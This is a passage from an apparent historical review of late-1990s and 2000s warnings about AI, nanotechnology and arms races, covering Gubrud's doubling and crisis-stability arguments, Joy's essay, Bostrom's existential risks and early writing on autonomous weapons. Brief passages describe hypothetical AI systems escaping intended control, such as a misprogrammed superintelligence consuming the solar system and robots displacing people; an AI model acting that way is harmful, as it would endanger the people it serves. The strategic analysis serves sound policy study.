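In 19 months, a government can photograph the new factories from orbit, debate them, hold an election and still respond. Countries have experienced build-ups at about this speed. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 48,000 in 1942, or three doublings in two years. That expansion stopped when the country ran short of workers and of car plants to convert, but automated factories could keep expanding until they ran short of ore or electricity.

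But slow races can also end in war. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 per cent of American tonnage in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, which was one reason Japan attacked when it did. Gubrud considered a similar case, in which an established power sees a rival catching up fast and feels compelled to attack it. So with AI but no assemblers, states would not panic over lost hours, but they would still face the older temptation to fight before the balance gets worse.

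Having better AI might matter more than having it first. The formula assumes that both sides double production at the same rate, but Gubrud thought exactly matched technologies were unrealistic. If two countries start with equal production, but AI lets one double its production every 12 months and the other every 15, then after ten years the first will have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ and the second by 2⁸. The first will then produce four times as much, and the gap will keep widening. The slower country can see this coming for years, and it can try to copy or steal the better system, make a deal, or attack first, as Japan did.

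His claim that AI alone leads to "essentially the same dilemmas" therefore fails for the arms race as he described it. Governments would face the same kind of competition, but they would have months or years to think.

### Enemies in the same water

Suppose that both sides finish their build-ups without fighting. Gubrud argued that they would still be in danger, because their forces would be mixed together. Countries own their land, but ships and satellites of every nation share the oceans and space. He reached his conclusion in several steps:

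1. During the Cold War, missile submarines kept the peace by hiding. Once a rival can fill the sea with tiny sensors, nothing as large as a Trident submarine can hide there.
2. Both sides then fill the sea with small fighting machines. Opposing machines end up close together throughout the water.
3. As the numbers rise, the distance between neighbouring enemies falls, and so does the time a weapon needs to reach its target.
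4. An attacker can send out a coded order in advance, so that all its machines fire at the same instant. The victim's warning signal can travel no faster than light, and in practice it travels more slowly.
5. The shorter the strike time, the more an attacker gains by going first.

A rough calculation shows how this might work. In a fixed volume, multiplying the number of machines by eight halves the distance between neighbours. If enemy machines start a kilometre apart and fire something that travels a kilometre per second, a shot takes one second to arrive. After twenty doublings there are about a million times as many machines, only ten metres apart, and a shot arrives in a hundredth of a second. Light takes about 17 thousandths of a second to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean, so the attack could be over everywhere before a warning reached the other side.

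Gubrud thought the logic applied even more strongly in near-Earth space, where some weapons might strike at the speed of light. Land borders worried him a little less, since missiles, however numerous, would still need some minutes to fly from the frontier to an enemy's strongholds.

The victim's machines may not need a warning from across the ocean, though. Each could fire back by itself as soon as its neighbour attacked. This would reduce the reward for surprise, but one faulty sensor could then start a battle across the ocean before any human knew. Gubrud mentioned automatic counterattack only as something too slow to save the victim, but the greater danger might be that it causes accidents.

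Without assemblers, much of this becomes implausible. Filling the North Atlantic alone with machines ten metres apart would take about 150 trillion of them, and the world's chip makers ship only about a trillion chips a year. The first step of the argument, exposing the submarines, requires far fewer machines. Placing one sensor in every square kilometre of the North Atlantic's surface would take about 41 million, well below the number of cars the world builds in a year. An automated industry could make that many, if engineers knew how to build one that could detect a quiet submarine half a kilometre away. So AI alone might well expose the submarines, even though it could not fill the sea with fighting machines.

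### A war machine that does not get tired

Gubrud included AI in his argument because he thought that people, more than materials or technology, had always limited the scale of industry and war, and that they had also limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Even engineers who believe the enemy is evil need sleep, and people make mistakes and resist being herded into pointless wars. With enough AI, he argued, production and fighting could run without people, and a government could order the whole system into action "without delay or resistance".

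This resembles Drexler's point about soldiers who refuse to fire, but Gubrud applied it to war between states, where tired and disobedient people have been both a danger and a safeguard. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, by one crew member's account, the exhausted captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. Automating the submarine would have removed both men. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a less hopeful comparison, in which an AI programmed to expect perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes during the crisis that real officials avoided.

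Gubrud also argued that AI would have advantages over human engineers in research. An engineer needs about twenty years of education, but a program that can do an engineer's work can be copied as fast as factories can supply computers. The program never gets distracted, and it can work directly with databases and automated test benches. He noted that electronic components pass signals about a million times faster than nerve cells. On this view, a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it.

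This is the strongest part of his case for AI alone, because software can improve in weeks while weapons take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives an example. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031. If an adversary's AI found a new way to track submarines in 2027, the Americans might be stuck with a vulnerable design for a long time. The adversary would still have to build and deploy its tracking system, and could not be sure it worked until it had been tried against real submarines, but deploying sensors is probably quicker than replacing a fleet.

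Gubrud also drew on Vinge's idea of a singularity here. He worried less about machines escaping human control than about a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". He compared accelerating progress to the tides near a black hole, which pull an object apart because its near side falls faster than its far side. For countries, this means that a two-year lag matters little when a generation of weapons lasts twenty years, but leaves a country four generations behind when a generation lasts six months.

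Gubrud thought the worst case might be assemblers arriving together with AI, or after engineers had already developed advanced AI. If assemblers came early, people would have time to get used to the idea of factories that copy themselves. Brown (1999), a member of a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, agreed only in part in *RE: Major Technologies*. He thought that if automated engineering came well before the first assembler, the first country to use assemblers militarily would have a few weeks' lead and could dominate everyone. But if both appeared in primitive form at the same time, governments could adjust and would have a good chance of avoiding war. Their disagreement depends mainly on whether the early versions are poor enough to slow everybody down, and neither man had much evidence about that.

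### A lead that nobody gets, and everybody fears

Gubrud qualified his conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete. He thought it unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were very refined, and even then he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He also thought most leaders of democracies would be appalled at the idea of attacking a large country without provocation, even if its nuclear weapons no longer worked.

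A country that fell behind could also build more bombs. Gubrud estimated that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought China or India could reach tens of thousands in a decade with ordinary technology. Assemblers could raise the numbers into the millions. Some of these bombs could spread radioactivity to disable delicate machines, which would also kill people. The result might be a new balance of terror, far worse than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

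His argument still holds despite these concessions because it depends on rivals' fear that somebody might get a decisive lead. They would want to make sure that nobody did, and Gubrud called this the most compelling reason to expect a race. Later writers have reasoned similarly about superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China would see an American superintelligence as a permanent threat to its security, and concludes that the danger of conflict makes mutual restraint the best policy for every state involved.

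Ten weeks before the conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the engineer Carl Feynman were already debating on a mailing list whether a decisive lead was so unlikely. Feynman expected progress in stages, each needing thousands of years of work by brilliant people, so nobody would get from the first to the last alone and in secret. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) replied that a superintelligence could do that work quickly, and Feynman agreed that progress would then be almost instantaneous. The next day Bostrom added that even if progress were slow, at some point one small step would bring an enormous military advantage.

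Feynman also asked why the leader would bother to attack. Assemblers would make conquest easier but less profitable, because a country that can make anything at home has little to gain from its neighbour's property. Bostrom answered that the leader stood to gain half the universe and could remove an enemy who might attack later. The second motive has appealed to many governments, though the first would appeal to very few. Bostrom conceded that nuclear weapons would probably retain some deterrent value in the early stages.

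Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19 and later a leading advocate of halting AI development, considered Gubrud's paper the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen. In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded that mutual assured destruction would not work, that threatened nuclear powers might strike first and that the world would blow up. He hoped to escape this by quickly building a powerful AI as an open-source project. Gubrud, more cautiously, thought a war was likely but that governments could do something about it.

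Gubrud's evidence that fear would be enough was the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban crisis. The United States stayed ready to strike first even after the Soviet Union had a credible deterrent, and the most dangerous period began when ballistic missiles cut the warning time to minutes. This is good evidence that a new weapon can frighten governments into very risky plans. But both sides eventually calmed down and accepted that neither could win, and missiles kept improving for three decades without another crisis as bad. Gubrud expected the next race to lead to war before technology levelled off again. The Cold War is a fairly hopeful precedent if AI brings one upheaval followed by a pause, but it is not much help if each upheaval arrives before governments have adjusted to the last.

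### Inspectors with a few minutes to spare

Gubrud thought the most urgent new step was a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. The United States had just tested a laser against a satellite, which appalled him. According to the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already banned weapons of mass destruction from space. Gubrud's treaty would have extended the ban to all other weapons. This fits his argument about crises, because enemies with no weapons in orbit cannot ambush each other there. He also wanted governments to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before those resources became worth fighting over.

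On Earth, Gubrud proposed voluntary transparency, in which countries would let treaty partners run monitoring equipment on their territory. Inspectors could never find every tiny machine, but he thought they could check for mass production of weapons and the facilities it would need.

The doubling formula gives the time inspectors would have to detect cheating, convince their government and get its own production started before their country was outnumbered three to one. If assemblers copied themselves every fifteen minutes, the inspectors would have about 24 minutes, and no treaty organisation has ever worked that fast. With factories that double in a year, they would have an ample 19 months. Transparency therefore suits AI-run industry much better than the assemblers for which Gubrud proposed it.

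It is less suited to the AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. An inspector can count the robots in a factory without learning how good the software is. Gubrud also recognised that a weak system of controls might collapse in a serious crisis. He wanted governments to set up controls in peacetime, but noticed that only public fear of war creates demand for arms control, and that people are least afraid when it would be easiest to achieve.

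Gubrud's call for nuclear disarmament fits badly with the rest of the paper, as he admitted, because he had argued that nuclear weapons might keep the new arsenals in check. He still thought it inexcusable to leave whole populations exposed to nuclear attack when the major powers had nothing serious to fight about. This was a reasonable view in 1997, but if nuclear weapons are the main deterrent to an attack, governments would be rash to give them up before they had a replacement.

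In its place, Gubrud wanted an "integrated international security system", which he also called a single global regime. Countries would keep their own domestic laws but give up some sovereignty, submit to inspection and cooperate militarily. Petersen and Egan read this as something short of a world government, which Gubrud warned could become a tyranny. The system would still demand a great deal of countries, and he did not describe a first version that a few of them could try. He later pursued a narrower aim, campaigning against autonomous weapons and criticising American policy on military robots in a comment in The New Atlantis.

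### Whether mutual vulnerability would survive

In his crisis argument, Gubrud shows that striking first could win a battle at sea or in orbit. To end deterrence, an attacker would also have to protect its own cities, which is much harder. If the victim had 1,000 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroyed 99 per cent of them and missile defences stopped four out of five of the rest, two would still get through. A government would have to want victory very badly to accept losing two cities, and it could not know in advance that it would lose only two.

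Gubrud tried to close this gap with shelters. He argued that assemblers could dig deep tunnels for a whole population, perhaps within days during a crisis, and build almost any number of interceptors. Insect-sized machines could enter enemy bases and disable the missiles beforehand. With AI alone, robots would need years to dig shelters for hundreds of millions of people. The work would be visible to satellites, and rivals would build more warheads in the meantime. Without a technology like assemblers, cities would probably remain vulnerable to missile attack for a long time.

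Sabotage and detection, however, might need better software more than new machinery. Gottemoeller (2021), an American arms-control negotiator, warned that emerging technologies could make retaliatory forces vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It describes a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, which is the first step of Gubrud's crisis argument, though it doesn't involve assemblers. They add that AI might find mobile missile launchers on land or make a very good missile defence possible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise thinks that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction.

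AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's view that AI may improve military deception enough to work as a "fog of war machine", filling the enemy's picture of the battlefield with false targets. If one sensor in a thousand gives a false alarm on a given day, a network of 41 million sensors would produce about 41,000 false submarine sightings that day, even before anyone deploys decoys. Better software would remove many of these false alarms, but the other side would have better software too. Geist's view is more plausible because an attacker must find nearly every submarine at the same moment, whereas the defender needs only a few to survive.

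Gubrud's fear does not depend entirely on whether the attack is possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that an adversary can locate hidden weapons could undermine deterrence. A government with that impression has several bad options: building more warheads, letting submarine captains fire on their own authority, or preparing to launch its land-based missiles as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview that Rodriguez summarises, likewise expect AI to encourage arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if it never undermines deterrence. Gubrud was probably wrong that AI alone would make a stable armed peace impossible, but AI could easily make such a peace more prone to accidents, because a government that launches on warning has only minutes to check whether the warning is real.

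## Bill Joy's warning about individuals, and the first military readers, 2000 to 2006

The most widely read warning of the period, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), was mostly about people who might have no government behind them, whereas Gubrud had feared governments with armies of machines. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had once worked for DARPA, putting the Unix operating system on the internet. In the long essay, which Wired magazine published in April 2000, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could bring about human extinction.

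Joy came to the subject partly by accident in the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say in a hotel bar after a conference that people were going to turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. The following summer a physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy now thought that computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which had left him cheerful in the 1980s, and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its warnings.

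### Weapons that need only knowledge

Joy began by contrasting the new technologies with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which governments had developed largely in their own laboratories. Building a nuclear bomb required closely guarded information and uranium or plutonium, which hardly anyone could obtain, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit and for civilian customers. Joy thought anyone who learned how to misuse them would not need rare materials or large facilities.

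He also thought that a small release could do enormous damage because engineered organisms, assemblers and robots, unlike bombs, might all copy themselves and keep spreading. He called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to give extreme individuals a power that only states had held before.

Joy gave no numbers, but a calculation shows why it matters how many people can build a weapon. Suppose ten governments have it, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is about 1 per cent. If a million people have it, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance is about 63 per cent. Threats of retaliation would not help much, since some of these people would be willing to die and others would expect never to be caught.

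Joy's claim that knowledge is enough is doubtful. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993 it infected nobody, apparently because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained much better material, but the FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 63 per cent above falls to about 1 per cent. Joy's argument therefore gets stronger whenever something replaces practical skill. He did not suggest that an AI system might do this by coaching an amateur, although that later became a common reason for linking AI with biological weapons.

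### Robots as successors

The robots in Joy's essay threaten people more as economic competitors than as weapons. He took much of his material on them from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared people to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined the two American continents, competitors from the north eliminated nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec imagined robot industries, without any war or military intent, bidding up the price of energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

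Joy also quoted a passage he had found in Kurzweil's book by Theodore Kaczynski, whose letter bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described two possible futures. In one, people come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would be suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and, since it no longer needs other people's labour, might decide to exterminate everyone else. The second future closely resembles Drexler's warning about states that can prosper without their people, and it is the nearest Joy came to treating AI as an instrument of power. He found some merit in the passage but did not develop its argument. His essay does not discuss robot soldiers, automated arms factories or AI systems that design weapons.

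Joy's warnings about weapons concerned biology and nanotechnology. His main worry about genetic engineering was that someone would create a plague, whether in war, by accident or as terrorism. He thought nanotechnology also had clear military and terrorist uses, including devices that would attack only one region or only people with certain genes.

Joy's essay treats self-copying as the danger its technologies share, but the idea fits robots badly. A virus can multiply in anybody's lungs. To build another robot, a robot would need motors, batteries and computer chips, and making those takes many mines and factories, which people could see and, if necessary, bomb. Joy called the move from an intelligent robot to a robot species "only a small step", but it looks like an enormous one unless assemblers work or robots already run most of industry.

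Joy also wrote that an arms race between governments over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are so hard to stop, but he gave the subject only a few sentences. An arms race would also make it harder to catch a lone attacker, because governments would have to share intelligence and open their laboratories to one another, which they don't do during an arms race.

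### The lesson of Los Alamos

Joy wanted scientists to learn from the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos began work on it because they feared Hitler might get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, then about to be formed, ought to know about atomic weapons before it started work. Joy thought the project's momentum was a more likely reason, since the first test was only weeks away. The physicists went ahead with the test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere.

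Oppenheimer then helped to write a report proposing that countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a version with added sanctions to the United Nations in June 1946, but the proposal failed. Joy accepted that Stalin would almost certainly have refused in any case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 it and the United States had both tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that people have to decide whether to build something long before it is nearly finished.

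That is a fair reading of 1945, but the comparison does not fit well with the rest of his essay. One government employed everybody at Los Alamos and could have ordered it closed, while nobody has that power over the world's biotechnology companies. The proposed international agency would have controlled uranium mines and processing plants, but Joy's main point was that the new technologies would not need such facilities.

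He nevertheless proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had considered and rejected defences such as Drexler's proposal to fill the world with protective machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy objected that this artificial immune system might attack living things, as real immune systems sometimes attack the body.

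Joy's best precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He explained that such weapons cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a rich country that invents them is mostly doing research for its enemies. This is a strong argument, and it applies to any weapon that consists largely of information. Because it appeals to self-interest, it can persuade even a government that doesn't trust its rivals.

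Joy's plan for checking compliance was much weaker. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering private companies, which he expected would resist to protect their secrets. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Negotiators had drafted a protocol that would have added visits, and the United States rejected it in July 2001, partly to protect confidential business information. Joy also asked scientists to swear an oath and to report colleagues who broke it, but he never listed the research he wanted them to give up.

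### The brakes that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid thought Joy had tunnel vision about technology. In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in a magazine in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and that reactors the size of a typewriter would drive cars. As late as 1974, experts were predicting that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It ended up with about 100. Engineers had run into unexpected problems, neighbours had protested, and coal and gas producers had defended their markets.

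Genetically modified food was a more recent example. In the late 1990s both its supporters and its opponents thought it was unstoppable. Then farmers tore up crops, European regulators intervened and consumers turned against it. The company behind a modified maize called StarLink earned less than $1 million from licensing it, but faced hundreds of millions of dollars in costs after the maize was found where it wasn't allowed.

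Brown and Duguid argued that nothing, including a self-copying machine, can copy itself without suitable surroundings. Existing artificial systems could do so only in carefully controlled conditions, and societies have long used sewers, quarantine and health codes to change the conditions in which harmful things spread. They added that a virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. This is less reassuring about a designed disease than about natural ones, because a designer could make people infectious for weeks before they fell ill.

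Brown and Duguid were more dismissive about robots. Experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility that robots would displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Brown and Duguid thought that a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old was almost as far away as ever. By 2026 this had become the most dated part of their reply. It was also irrelevant to weapons, because an army can make good use of a robot that lacks those abilities.

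Their nuclear example also weakens their argument. Langer was wrong about the car, but five years after his article the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. Social resistance had held back the reactor far more than the bomb. A food company has to please shoppers, regulators and courts, while a weapons laboratory has one customer and can work in secret. The resistance Brown and Duguid described is real, but it is weakest for weapons, which most concerned Drexler and Gubrud.

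They also worried about what frightened people might do. Thomas Malthus, by their account, calculated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 unless something checked it. It grew about sixfold, but his reasoning helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. They feared that exaggerating the new dangers would make civil liberties seem dispensable. Instead of relying on Joy's principled scientists, they wanted new institutions like those governments created after 1945 to deal with nuclear energy. They were perhaps closer to Joy than they realised, because his inspectors would have needed an institution too. Neither side described one in enough detail for a government to build it.

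Kurzweil had already written about computers and twenty-first-century warfare in a magazine column, *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993). In his replies to Joy, collected in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that relinquishment would fail because only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop such broad fields of research. Even then, the least responsible people would continue the work underground, and the honest scientists who might have developed defences would have lost their expertise. He was willing to give up narrow technologies, such as assemblers able to copy themselves in the wild, and he wanted much more money for defences.

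Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the computer virus. People release new ones all the time, and programmers have kept the damage tolerable. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anybody, but he thought this meant that more people were willing to write them and that society put less effort into stopping them. Both points are reasonable, but computer users can restore lost data from backups, and programmers have learned from thousands of outbreaks. Defenders could not learn that way if a single outbreak could kill most of humanity.

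Kurzweil was right about blanket bans, though Joy had not quite asked for one. Partial relinquishment can be worthwhile without stopping every criminal. If it kept governments and large companies from perfecting a weapon, amateurs would have no finished weapon to copy. Joy found the same reasoning behind the American decision on biological weapons.

### An army writer changes his mind about the danger

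Some military readers had reached Joy's main point before he did. Thomas K. Adams, a retired American lieutenant colonel, predicted that information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology would together cause "a tremendous diffusion of power". His article, *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies* (Adams, 1998), appeared in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College.

Adams expected the beneficiaries to include organised criminals, urban gangs, cults and private armies. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Dutch hacker took details of American deployments from Pentagon computers and offered them to the Iraqis, who did not believe him. Adams thought that small general-purpose factories anywhere in the world might later produce weapons. Rich cities such as Vancouver might break away from their countries, creating new states and more borders to fight over. He expected tanks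 and warships to become obsolete before long.

In Adams's 1998 article, computers matter because they move information and let small groups act. The article does not discuss thinking machines, but it does make a historical point relevant to arguments about a decisive lead. In 1945 the American armed forces were, in one historian's judgment, at least ten years ahead of any others. Less than five years later, much weaker opponents fought them to a standstill in Korea. The United States still had far more atomic bombs than anyone else but chose not to use them, so the value of a lead depends on what a government is willing to do with it.

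Three years later he returned to the journal with a different worry. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) focuses on machines instead of small groups. He observed that radar had already taken war beyond human senses, since crews were firing at green marks on a screen. The Navy's Phalanx gun could find, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. In 2000 a Senate committee had set a goal for a third of American deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen.

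Adams predicted that new weapons would be so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct a battle, and that the weapons would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". Each step towards this would seem sensible at the time. A commander with more reports than his staff could read would let a computer sort them. If enemy missiles could arrive in seconds, he would let the computer fire too, which would leave him little to decide.

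CPSR's founders had described the same pressure in 1985 but concluded that the machines would not be capable enough, whereas Adams assumed that they would be. He kept only the part of the AI argument that concerns speed. His version doesn't require superintelligence or self-replicating factories, so it is much easier to believe than Gubrud's. It also predicts less, because a war that no human directs might still be small.

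Such weapons were hard to build, and the US Army fell far short of the Senate's target of having a third of its combat vehicles running without crews by 2015. Interest in the subject continued, however, and *Parameters* printed Adams again in 2011.

### Deterrence theory after September 11

Gubrud's paper reached the Pentagon's university in March 2002, when the National Defense University published the short study by John Petersen and Dennis Egan. Petersen ran a research institute that tried to anticipate global trends, and Egan was a Coast Guard captain in charge of the National Response Center. Their study carried the usual disclaimer that it did not represent official policy.

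Petersen and Egan quoted Gubrud at length, including his claim that deterrence would become obsolete between rivals armed with nanotechnology and his question whether countries would give up "the warrior tradition". But they were writing six months after the September 11 attacks and applied his words to terrorism. They saw the same features in both problems, such as cheap weapons and enemies without a state. They also quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had said in 1995 that he kept picturing "five smart guys from Somalia" with the means to turn the world upside down.

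This applies Gubrud's conclusion to the danger Joy described, which it does not fit. Gubrud had argued from matched forces at close quarters, and a terrorist cell has no fleet to attack by surprise. Deterrence may well fail against such a cell, but only because there is nothing to retaliate against.

They thought poverty and the gap between rich and poor were the greatest threat to security, and that nanotechnology might provide cheap energy, food and clean water for everybody. They wanted the armed forces to prevent wars by helping to spread these benefits, which was an unusual proposal for a military publication. It could succeed only if nanotechnology worked extremely well, and nanotechnology that capable could also be used for weapons.

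Petersen and Egan were too sure that molecular electronics would arrive soon. RAND had predicted that the technology would have no significant effect before 2015. Petersen and Egan disagreed, citing a device that Bell Laboratories had announced in October 2001, and thought it unlikely that practical use would take another thirteen years. The device was the work of Jan Hendrik Schön. In September 2002 an inquiry found that he had fabricated data on a large scale, and Nature later retracted the paper about the device.

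They gave AI one sentence, about Kurzweil's expectation that computers would overtake people around 2029 and reduce them to subservience. They left out Gubrud's claim that AI alone might upset deterrence.

### AI as an accident

Bostrom, who had argued about decisive leads on a mailing list in 1997, brought the subject to academic philosophy. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He thanked Joy and Gubrud for their help.

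Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction, offering the order as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. On nanotechnology, he repeated the argument that rivals would have strong reasons to build faster and to strike first, perhaps stronger than with nuclear weapons. He noted that the nuclear arms race had happened even though people had predicted it.

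AI has no role in that arms race. It appears as the cause of an accident, in which careless programming leads a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem to turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It also appears as a route to tyranny, if a small, ambitious group controls the first superintelligence and fixes the world's future to suit its own tastes. The kind of AI Gubrud described, which ran mines and planned battles as instructed, is absent.

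This separation made the technical problem of building a safe machine much clearer and led to much later research. But it also made a conflict in Bostrom's advice harder to see. He wanted to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He thought early superintelligence would be good because it would greatly speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between dangerous replicators and a defence against them. Gubrud feared AI for nearly the same reason, since faster progress makes any lag between rivals more dangerous. Bostrom's advice is sound only if one cautious group has the machine, or if everyone who has one cooperates.

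Bostrom was also the first of these writers to argue that a preventive attack could be a duty in extreme cases. He imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler, that destructive replicators were much easier to make than a defence, and that other laboratories were close behind. Most countries would accept controls, and those that refused would face pressure and finally force, even if they had attacked nobody. He thought that going ahead without controls would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

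It is hard to disagree with Bostrom if all his assumptions hold. In practice, the attacker would have to be right about a secret programme in another country. In March 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Bostrom asked that any attack be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the people of the country attacked. He did not say who would check the evidence beforehand, or what to do if the country that refused had nuclear weapons.

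### From assemblers to autonomous weapons

Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American think tank, stayed closest to Gubrud's account of states. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005), he argued that mutual assured destruction and trade had prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both, much as Gubrud had expected. Inspectors could follow a nuclear programme fairly easily, but with molecular manufacturing a country might design a weapon in secret and make it in vast numbers overnight, so other countries would not know how strong it was about to become.

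Treder imagined portable factories that could each make their own weight in products every day, and he expected far more countries to have them than had nuclear weapons. He also adopted Joy's fear of small groups, in the form of coups, civil wars and terrorism, but rejected relinquishment as impractical and a waste of enormous benefits. He mainly proposed more research, including a list of thirty studies. He did not discuss AI, so little of his argument about an arms race holds if assemblers are impossible.

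The German physicist Jürgen Altmann was more cautious, concentrating on what engineers might produce in ten to twenty years. He complained in *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2004) that studies of nanotechnology largely ignored its military uses, although more than a quarter of spending under the American national programme went to military work. *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann, 2006) listed very small computers, robots, missiles and satellites; firearms without metal; implants in soldiers' bodies; and autonomous fighting systems. Gubrud worked with him on some of this.

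Preventive arms control means restricting a weapon before anybody has deployed it. Altmann assessed whether each of about thirty possible uses would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, encourage arms races, make a crisis more dangerous, or harm people in peacetime. Better sensors for detecting germ weapons raised little concern and might help inspectors. Armed autonomous systems raised more concern because they could endanger the laws of war and make a military standoff less stable. He recommended bans or limits on eight uses, including autonomous weapons.

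This is far more useful to a diplomat than a scenario of an ocean full of assemblers, and it can be checked. When Altmann reviewed his estimates about ten years later, he found that roughly a third of his dates had been about right and that the rest needed another five to ten years. Treder (2007) reviewed the book in *Nanotechnology at War*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded.

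Altmann judged that military computers were too similar to civilian ones for limits to be practical. The same reasoning applies to most AI software, so a treaty like his could ban an armed robot but still let its designers improve the program that controls it. Such a treaty would not address Gubrud's fear of AI running factories and weapons laboratories.

Officers were also writing about weapons they might soon command. In February 2005, Guetlein, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, discussed the ethics and doctrine of armed robots in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Guetlein, 2005) and described their use as rapidly expanding. Altmann later helped found a committee of academics that campaigned for limits on such weapons.

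## The evidence behind the early warnings and how it has held up

None of the early warnings rested on an experiment with a dangerous AI system, because nobody had one. Gubrud wrote about confrontations between automated armies and de Garis about how artilects might treat people, but neither could observe what he described. They and the others argued from trends in computing and war deaths, calculations about molecules, the history of nuclear weapons and the opinions of experts they trusted. Most of that evidence now looks either better or much worse than it did then.

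### The price of a brain

The dates in the warnings came mainly from the falling cost of computing. To turn that trend into a forecast of AI, a writer also needed to know how much computing a brain does. The most influential answer came from Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Joy quoted on the fate of the marsupials. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked upwards from the retina, one of the best understood parts of the nervous system:

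1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

He predicted that computers this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

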